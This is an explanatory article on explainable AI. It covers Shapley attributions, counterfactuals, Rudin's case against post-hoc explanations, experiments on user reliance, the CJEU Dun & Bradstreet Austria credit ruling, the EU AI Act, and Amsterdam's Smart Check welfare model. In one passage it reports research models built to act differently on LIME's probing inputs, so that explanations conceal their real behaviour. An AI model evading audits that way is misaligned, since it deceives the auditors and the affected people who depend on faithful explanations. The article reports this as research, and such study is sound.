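# Explainable AI and whether explanations help people evaluate algorithmic decisions

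## What explainable AI is for and how its success is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that give people reasons for what an AI system decides or recommends. When a bank's software turns down a loan, one method might list the facts about the applicant that lowered the score. When a program flags a mole as suspicious, another might colour the part of the photograph that most influenced the result. The idea is older than today's machine learning. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could display which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis.

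Modern systems are harder to explain because nobody writes their rules by hand. A neural network learns from examples and stores what it learns in millions of numerical parameters. People can inspect its inputs and outputs but cannot directly follow how it turns one into the other, so researchers call it a black-box model. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, attribute part of the difficulty to human memory, because the model has more parameters than anyone can hold in mind. They add that a doctor who examined the parameters would be no closer to knowing why the model had produced a particular diagnosis.

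Explainable AI (XAI) matters most for high-stakes decisions, those with serious effects on someone's health, money, liberty or rights. In many such settings the software only advises, and a doctor, judge or loan officer makes the final decision. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a large XAI programme whose stated aim was to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. By the standard of appropriate trust, an explanation fails if it makes people trust a bad recommendation, even if they like the explanation.

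### Four goals and the people behind them

Advocates promote XAI as a way to achieve transparency, accountability, security and fairness. Different people support each of these goals, and they want to use explanations for different purposes.

Transparency matters first to the person a decision affects. A refused applicant wants to know which facts counted so they can correct a wrong record or find out what to change. The system's user, such as a loan officer or doctor, wants transparency to help decide whether to follow the advice in a particular case.

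Auditors, regulators and courts are concerned with accountability. An explanation should help them establish who is responsible for a decision and whether the decision complied with the law, and it should give the affected person something specific to contest. Transparency does not guarantee any of this, since a company can publish every input to its model without anyone taking responsibility for the results.

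Developers and security testers use explanations to look for a model's weak points before an attacker exploits them or they cause an accident. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that explanations can help people test a system for vulnerabilities, but that someone who collects enough of them may be able to work out the system's proprietary inner workings.

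To judge whether a system is fair, auditors, developers and members of groups who suspect that it treats them worse want to see whether its output depends on race or sex, or on a proxy such as a postcode.

There is no standard list of principles, and even the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, has more than one. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* sorts explanations by content into six types. Four of these cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what steps the organisation took towards fairness, and how it ensured safety and performance, which correspond quite well to the four goals. But the ICO's *The principles to follow* starts with transparency and accountability, which it presents as extensions of duties under European data-protection law, and then covers the context of use and the effects on people and society.

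Phillips and colleagues at NIST propose a different set of four principles. An explainable system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs ("explanation"), the intended audience should understand those reasons ("meaningful"), and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached its output ("explanation accuracy"). The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough ("knowledge limits"). For example, software that identifies birds should not name a species when someone uploads a picture of an apple.

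These principles describe a good explanation, whereas the four goals are the reasons people want explanations. NIST's report lists transparency, accountability, security and fairness alongside explainability as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. A system could therefore meet all four principles and none of the goals. A refused applicant may learn, accurately and in plain words, that missed payments led to the refusal, and still not know whether the lender's rule is fair. The "knowledge limits" principle matches none of the goals, although a warning that a case lies outside the system's competence might help a user more than any explanation of how the system handled it.

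### One refused loan, explained several ways

A small invented credit score makes the main types of explanation easy to compare. Suppose a lender computes

score = 600 + 2 × (income in thousands − 40) − 30 × missed payments

and requires at least 580. An applicant with an income of 35 and two missed payments scores 600 − 10 − 60 = 530, and the lender refuses the loan.

A *feature attribution* assigns to each input the amount by which it raised or lowered the output, relative to a reference case. Suppose the reference is a person with an income of 40 and no missed payments, who would score 600. The applicant scores 70 points less than that person, 10 because of income and 60 because of missed payments. For images, the equivalent is a *heat map*, which colours the regions that influenced the output.

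A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ for the output to change. With no missed payments, the applicant would have scored 590 and received the loan. With the two missed payments and an income of 60, the score would have been exactly 580. One missed payment and an income of 45 would also have given 580. All these statements are true, so a lender that sends only one chooses what the applicant learns. It is unclear how much any of them helps, since nobody can undo a missed payment and going from 35 to 60 means a 71% rise in income. Companies have a reason to like counterfactuals, which need not reveal how the model works.

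An *example-based explanation* would show the loan officer past applicants with similar incomes and payment records, and whether they repaid. A *language-model explanation* gives the reasons in prose written by a large language model, which might describe the applicant's payment history. It is the easiest type to read, but it could cite missed payments even if they had no effect on the refusal.

Attributions are less objective than they look, because someone has to choose the reference. If the reference person instead earns 50 and has missed one payment, and so scores 590, income and missed payments each account for −30. Missed payments were six times as important as income and are now equally important, although the applicant and the formula have not changed. The survey *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the choice of reference, or baseline, heavily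 influences the result, and that a neutral baseline may not exist.

The credit score is a plain sum, so each input's share is easy to read off. Most models are not like that. Suppose the lender also deducts 20 points from anyone who has both an income below 40 and a missed payment. The applicant now scores 510. Which input should bear the extra 20 points? The usual answer comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on it the widely used method SHAP. The Shapley value of input *i* is

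$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs without *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The bracketed term is the change in output from adding *i* to *S*. The fraction weights each group so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

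Two inputs can be added in only two orders. Relative to the original reference person, adding income first changes the score by −10 (600 to 590), and adding it after the missed payments changes the score by −30 (540 to 510), for an average of −20. Missed payments change the score by −60 or −80, for an average of −70. The two averages add up to the 90-point shortfall, and each includes half of the joint penalty.

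Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one contribution per input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The contributions sum to the model's output. An absent input receives a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes the same or more, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share does not fall. In the simple version of the credit score, the formula correctly gives −10 and −60.

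The uniqueness result doesn't settle what it means for an input to be "absent". A model needs some value for every input, so analysts can substitute values from one reference person, from randomly drawn past applicants, or from random draws limited to applicants who resemble this one. Each choice yields a different set of Shapley values. Exact computation is also slow, since the number of groups doubles with every input and passes a million at twenty, so in practice the software often estimates the values. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing the mathematical problems introduces new complications, such as the need for causal reasoning, and that a rule for dividing winnings is not naturally suited to what people want from an explanation.

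### Explaining a black box or replacing it

The original credit formula hardly needs an explanation method, because anyone can read it and recompute the score. It is an interpretable model, one simple enough that its own workings explain its output. For a black box, analysts have to produce a *post-hoc* explanation, after the fact and usually with separate software. SHAP and LIME are two popular methods for doing this. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs.

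Post-hoc methods raise the problem of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what produced the model's output. NIST calls this "explanation accuracy", and it does not depend on whether the output is right. The attribution of −10 and −60 is faithful to the lender's formula even if the formula predicts repayment poorly. An unfaithful explanation can also sound convincing. NIST's report describes how Slack and colleagues built models that behave one way on real cases and another way on the altered copies that LIME generates, so that the explanation hides what the model does to real people.

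The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against relying on post-hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the black box perfectly would be an equally good model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

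Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin's objection is that a stand-in can reproduce a model's outputs while using different inputs. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS might use only those and still produce scores that race helps to predict. (That would not make its effects on Black defendants fair, but it would make the explanation false.)

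Rudin disputes the usual argument that accuracy requires a black box, calling it a myth at least for tables of meaningful facts such as age, income or number of arrests. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. Using that many factors also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. A readable model also lets a judge see what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

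Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how well interpretable alternatives perform. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that interpretability is much harder even to define for images, where neural networks have a large advantage. A model with a simple form isn't necessarily interpretable, either. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that somebody has to verify.

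In the main reply, Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, but deny that this makes them useless. They point out that we rely on human experts even though the reasons experts give often do not match the mental process behind their judgement, and that scientists make good use of idealised models that are literally false. They argue that what matters is whether the explanation helps. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone, and another in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs.

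How well Hatherley and colleagues' reply answers Rudin's objection depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race needs a faithful answer, and a helpful approximation could be worse than none, so the objection largely stands for accountability and fairness. But for a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis, an imperfect explanation is good enough if it exposes more of the AI's mistakes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes a continuing debate in which researchers recommend these methods for finding bugs and detecting discrimination while negative results accumulate. The reply does mean that experiments can settle part of this dispute, provided they measure the right outcome.

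### Trust, reliance and the errors users catch

Many experiments measure trust, a user's attitude towards the system, usually by questionnaire. Trust differs from reliance, which is what the user does with the system's advice. A nurse may distrust a program but have to follow it, or think highly of it but overrule it in a particular case. Uninformative explanations can also produce good questionnaire results. Hatherley and colleagues, in conceding some evidence to the critics, cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones.

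People use advice well when they rely on it appropriately, which means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. The most common measure, used in 16 of the experiments, was the accuracy of the final decision.

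The accuracy of users' decisions, an obvious goal, can rise while users become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One group of users sees only the AI's answers (prediction-only support), while a similar group sees the same answers with explanations. Because each case has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

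| | Prediction only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong AI answers followed (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 74 | 80 |
| Error recovery rate | 50% | 20% |

The error recovery rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that users reject and replace with the right one. Explanations have raised accuracy by six points while cutting error recovery from 10 cases in 20 to 4 in 20, because users followed the AI in 92 of 100 cases instead of 74. Accepting 92 answers at random would be expected to yield about 75 correct decisions, compared with about 64 for accepting 74 at random. Following the AI more often would therefore add about 11 correct decisions even if users never looked at the cases, nearly twice the gain that users achieved.

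The AI working alone also gets 80 cases right, so the human reviewer now adds nothing to the total, though someone who only counts correct decisions might still be happy with the result. If users went on following right and wrong answers at the same rates, explanations would increase the number of correct decisions only when the AI was right more than two times in three. At 60% accuracy, the group without explanations would get 68 cases right and the group with them 65. The experiment *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that as people follow an AI more, their accuracy converges on the AI's own.

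Error recovery is no better as a sole measure. A user who rejected all the AI's advice would score 100% on it but get only 20 cases right. It is more useful to compare how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. In the example, those rates are 80% and 50% without explanations, and 95% and 80% with them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes a version of this distinction. It separates two kinds of loss, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell when to follow it, and measures both against a rational decision-maker with the same information.

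Explanations can raise people's confidence in their decisions without reliably making those decisions more accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports on 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews in fraud detection and similar work, with eight variants of Shapley explanation or with none. No variant reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly 50 to 60%. Standard technical scores did not predict which explanations people would find clear or reassuring. One of these scores tests faithfulness by removing the supposedly important inputs and checking how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The paper identifies a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but its measures do not show how many wrong answers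 the analysts accepted because of an explanation.

Even a count of wrong answers followed can mislead, because some of the 16 in the example may be mistakes the user would have made unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first decision already agrees with the AI, researchers cannot infer reliance from the final one. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Comparing randomly assigned groups partly solves the problem without asking for an initial decision. The users' own mistakes should be about equally common in both groups, so the explanations account for the rise from 10 wrong answers followed to 16, although researchers cannot identify which six cases they were.

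## A court ruling on transparency and accountability in credit scoring

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated the customer not creditworthy. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the check had reached that result. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court set out what a company has to explain to someone in CK's position.

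The operator had obtained the check from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit-assessment company. CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose the logic behind the result. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold any further information. It had already given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for CK to understand where the score came from.

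That ruling was final, but D&B added nothing to what it had said, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK sued again before Vienna's Administrative Court, which noticed that D&B's account did not fit the facts. The information D&B had given CK, including the score, pointed to a very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated CK as unable to pay €10 a month. "Equal weighting" therefore did not seem to describe the calculation that had led to CK being refused the contract.

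The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should hand over. The expert listed four things: the personal data D&B had used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value, such as the limits of an age band. The expert said D&B should also supply a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this disclosure EU law requires.

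### What the company has to explain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

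Article 22 could apply to D&B even though D&B had not itself refused CK anything. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the CJEU's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

To interpret "meaningful", the CJEU compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch word means useful and the Romanian one relevant, while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both understandable and useful. It held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. The explanation also had to let CK understand which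 personal data D&B had used.

Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation does not meet this standard, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. A formula as short as the one for the invented credit score, which has only two inputs, might well meet it. A company also cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse not to explain it.

The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires explanations to be faithful. This could cause trouble for lenders with black-box models, because someone could object that a post-hoc approximation does not describe the procedure the lender actually applied. The CJEU did not have to settle this. The judgment doesn't establish that D&B used machine learning, and the GDPR covers any automated processing, however simple.

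### Counterfactuals and trade secrets

The CJEU made one concrete suggestion about the form of an explanation. It said the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This would be a counterfactual explanation. But the CJEU only permitted the court to accept such an explanation, and did not say how many variations a company must report or who chooses them.

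The choice of counterfactual matters in a case like CK's. Suppose D&B had said that CK would have passed if ten years older. CK could not use that information to obtain the contract, but it would be an excellent reason to contest the refusal. A statement about income might do more to help CK pass next time but give CK less to complain about. A company that picks its own counterfactuals would probably prefer the second kind.

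The CJEU rejected D&B's position that trade secrecy alone justified withholding an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or personal data about other people, must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case.

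This arrangement also affects who can check the explanation. The Vienna court had worried that the right would be worthless if companies could give false explanations undetected. The CJEU only partly resolved this worry. D&B must give CK the profile it sent to the phone company and explain why it differed from the result it had told CK about. But the judgment does not entitle applicants to enough material to verify every explanation themselves. The expert wanted the list of other people's scores for this purpose, but that list contains third-party data and so goes to the authority or court first.

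### What CK could do with the explanation

CK could check the personal data for mistakes and have them corrected. The right to access this data comes from a different part of Article 15, which applies whether or not a company has used the data in an automated decision. This right will probably matter more as lenders look beyond credit histories. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes models that use alternative data to assess people with sparse credit records, and warns that these models may make mistakes.

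The explanation is mainly meant to help people contest the decision. The CJEU reasoned that people cannot effectively challenge a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. If CK learned that the score depended heavily on address, for example, CK could point to years of paid bills and ask a person to review the case. This would hold D&B accountable in a real but limited way, since it would have to defend that reason to CK.

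CK would still not learn how D&B treats other people. A counterfactual might show that changing CK's recorded sex would have changed the result, but not whether women fail the check more often than men or whether address serves as a proxy for ethnic origin. Answering those questions requires data on many applicants. CK would also not learn how well the scores predict who will pay their bills. Even the expert's list would not have shown this, because it contained scores but no record of who later paid. Regulators can demand such records, but an individual's right to an explanation does not cover them.

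Few people would pursue a dispute over €10 a month for as long as CK did. The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court had ordered D&B to explain itself, and it only interpreted the law, leaving the Vienna court to apply it.

### Notices of refusal in the United States

American applicants get less of an explanation but get it more easily. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision. A lender may not simply say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score",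 which gives the applicant about as little information as D&B's "equal weighting".

The reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help, and a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can list "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough. So an American notice resembles a feature attribution without the numbers, and the lender does not have to provide a counterfactual.

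The reasons in the notice also depend on the choice of reference case. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. An applicant whose income is far below the general average but typical of people who just passed might see "income" listed under the second method but not the first.

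When a lender relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties that would have helped CK. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and disclose the credit score it used, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. These rules would make it harder for a company to show an applicant one score while the lender acted on another.

### The AI Act and decisions that people make with AI

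Many loan decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a loan officer makes them with advice from software. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers these too. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right applies even when a human is involved in the decision. It covers only uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, and most but not all of those. Credit assessment is included. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

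It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since August 2026.

But the Omnibus also rewrote the exemption for older systems. The Act now applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts the credit-scoring systems that private lenders use today from nearly everything in the Act except its bans on certain practices, and so from Article 86. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering only the postponed requirements, in which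 case a refused applicant could already demand an explanation. The postponed sections also include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, which complicates the question. The literal reading seems the more natural one, since the exemption refers to "this Regulation" and not to the postponed sections, but only a court can settle it.

### Whether explanations make users feel less responsible

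Article 86 assumes that a person or organisation can answer for the decision. This assumption is less certain if the loan officer regards the decision as the software's. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether explanations encourage this attitude.

The researchers recruited 200 people online and asked each to judge whether twelve used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. An AI system gave an answer for each car, and the researchers recorded when participants changed their minds. They randomly assigned 102 people to see SHAP explanations along with the AI's answers, while the other 98 saw only the answers. The model was 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers tampered with some of its inputs until it was right on only half of the cars. Participants never found out how well they or the AI were doing. Afterwards, they rated how transparent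 and competent the AI seemed, and how much responsibility it bore for the outcomes.

Over the twelve tasks, people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help 0.6 times. The AI's advice therefore did more harm than good, which is unsurprising because it was no more accurate than a coin toss.

The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. People who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more frequent harmful changes of mind. In a statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived transparency was associated with an increase in harmful changes of 0.21 standard deviations through trust and 0.22 through responsibility. Apart from these two routes, transparency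 seemed to protect people, with an association of −0.26, but the total association was still +0.17.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can act as a persuasive cue, and they stress that trust and responsibility predicted harmful changes of mind but not helpful ones. However, the total association between perceived transparency and helpful changes was also +0.17. People who perceived more transparency seem to have followed the AI more whether its advice was right or wrong, without getting better at telling when to follow it.

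The evidence that explanations caused any of this is weak. The researchers randomised who saw explanations, but they only measured how transparent people found the AI; they didn't randomise it. Someone who likes computers might rate the AI highly on everything and also follow it more. Because the questionnaire came last, people might also have rated the AI as competent to justify having followed it. Comparing the two randomised groups directly avoids these problems, but the differences are small. The correlations in the paper imply that people with explanations rated the AI's competence and its responsibility about 0.3 points higher, and made about 0.3 more harmful changes across twelve tasks. With 200 participants, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

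Pricing cars online is also very different from refusing someone credit. Nobody in the experiment had to answer for a mistake, whereas a loan officer answers to a manager and perhaps an angry applicant, and might therefore feel more responsible for the decision. Handling hundreds of similar cases might also weaken that sense of responsibility. Matschak and colleagues recommend reminding users that the final decision is theirs and making them justify any change of mind that follows an explanation, but their experiment tested neither measure.

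## Fairness in Amsterdam's interpretable welfare-fraud model

CK's explanation would not have shown whether the company treated migrants worse than other people. The city of Amsterdam let journalists examine that question for Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. In 2023 the city gave its code and documents to journalists from the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and it later ran their tests on its own data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives most of the figures.

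Investigations are unpleasant for applicants. Officials can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of cases. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a higher share of faulty applications. It also wanted to avoid repeating recent scandals. A national system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud had led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021.

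Amsterdam wanted people to be able to see why its model, Smart Check, marked a welfare application for investigation. In the model's public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city promises that the algorithm makes clear which data led it to mark the application. Staff would then check the application themselves, and the city planned to train them not to trust the model too much.

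### A model made of curves

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), an interpretable model of the general kind that Rudin recommends. An EBM has one curve for each input, which converts the input's value into a number of points. It adds up these points, together with those from a few terms that each depend on a pair of inputs:

$$\text{total} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

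Here β₀ is a starting value, *xᵢ* is the applicant's value for input *i*, and *fᵢ* is the curve for that input. The second sum covers only the chosen pairs. The training software builds the curves in many small steps, adjusting one input's curve at a time, so they can follow the patterns in the data. The model then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)).

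An invented applicant has a starting value of 0.10. The number of addresses on file adds 0.35, assets subtract 0.20, a pair of inputs adds 0.05, and everything else cancels out. The total is 0.30, which the model converts to a score of 0.57. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so this applicant would face further investigation. Without the points for addresses, the score would be 0.49. Anyone with the model's curves can do this calculation, and the explanation is faithful because it uses the same arithmetic as the model.

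The model had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An early version used year of birth, but the city dropped it after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory committee that included welfare recipients. According to openresearch.amsterdam, which hosts the city's account of the project, the team explained the variables clearly enough for the council to take part meaningfully. Transparency therefore changed the model, although a plain list of inputs might have been enough. The council still told the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

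The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been biased against migrants in those investigations, the model could learn the same bias. The past cases were also unrepresentative, because more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. Someone reading an explanation of a score would not see either problem, even if the explanation was faithful to the model.

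### Counting wrong flags by group

The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Suppose a much simpler model flags everyone with three or more addresses, and this includes 10 of 100 Dutch applicants and 30 of 100 non-Dutch applicants. If half of the flagged people in each group have done nothing wrong, the model has wrongly flagged 5% of the Dutch group and 15% of the non-Dutch group.

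Everyone flagged would receive the same explanation, "three or more addresses", which is true and does not mention nationality. Someone who read all 40 copies still could not find the disparity without knowing each person's group and who was actually at fault.

Amsterdam first tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers' own errors, by contrast, more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

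Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

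Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But groups can be equal on this measure even when blameless applicants in one are much more likely to be wrongly flagged. For example, two groups of 100 people are equal on this measure if the model wrongly flags 10 people in each. If 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second had submitted correct applications, a blameless applicant would have a 12.5% chance of being wrongly flagged in the first group and a 50% chance in the second.

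To correct the bias, the data team reweighted the training cases. Among applications that had needed investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the opposite among applications that had not needed investigating. This worked on the old applications, where the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the Western and non-Western groups.

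However, the gap on the last measure in the table grew, which the table's other figures may explain. If wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants fell from 17.7 to 13.7 per 100, matching the Dutch figure, while correct flags stayed at 35.4, only 28% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. Reweighting also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not checked for that. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might discriminate against migrant women even if it treated migrants fairly as a whole.

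Once the group figures have shown a gap, readable curves can help trace it to particular terms. An EBM adds up its terms, so the difference between two groups' average totals is exactly the sum of the differences in their average points for each term. An auditor might find that addresses account for most of the gap and reconsider that input. The auditor would still need each applicant's nationality to compare the groups, and would have to establish whether the higher scores were justified.

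### The live pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

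By contrast, the city reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree on whether the model could be compared with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while the story republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications.

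The result for women may be inconclusive. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 200 of the men and 244 of the women, also a 22% difference, the probability would be only about 1%.

The model flagged too many people. It had learned from cases in which most people needed investigating, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have raised the threshold, but that doing so would not have been a simple fix for the bias.

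Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The project manager wanted perhaps another twelve months of testing, but the city council backed Groot Wassink the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were biased too. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes the city's claim, made before the results came in, that the model treats most groups more equally than the old process.

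### What users do when an explanation looks unfair

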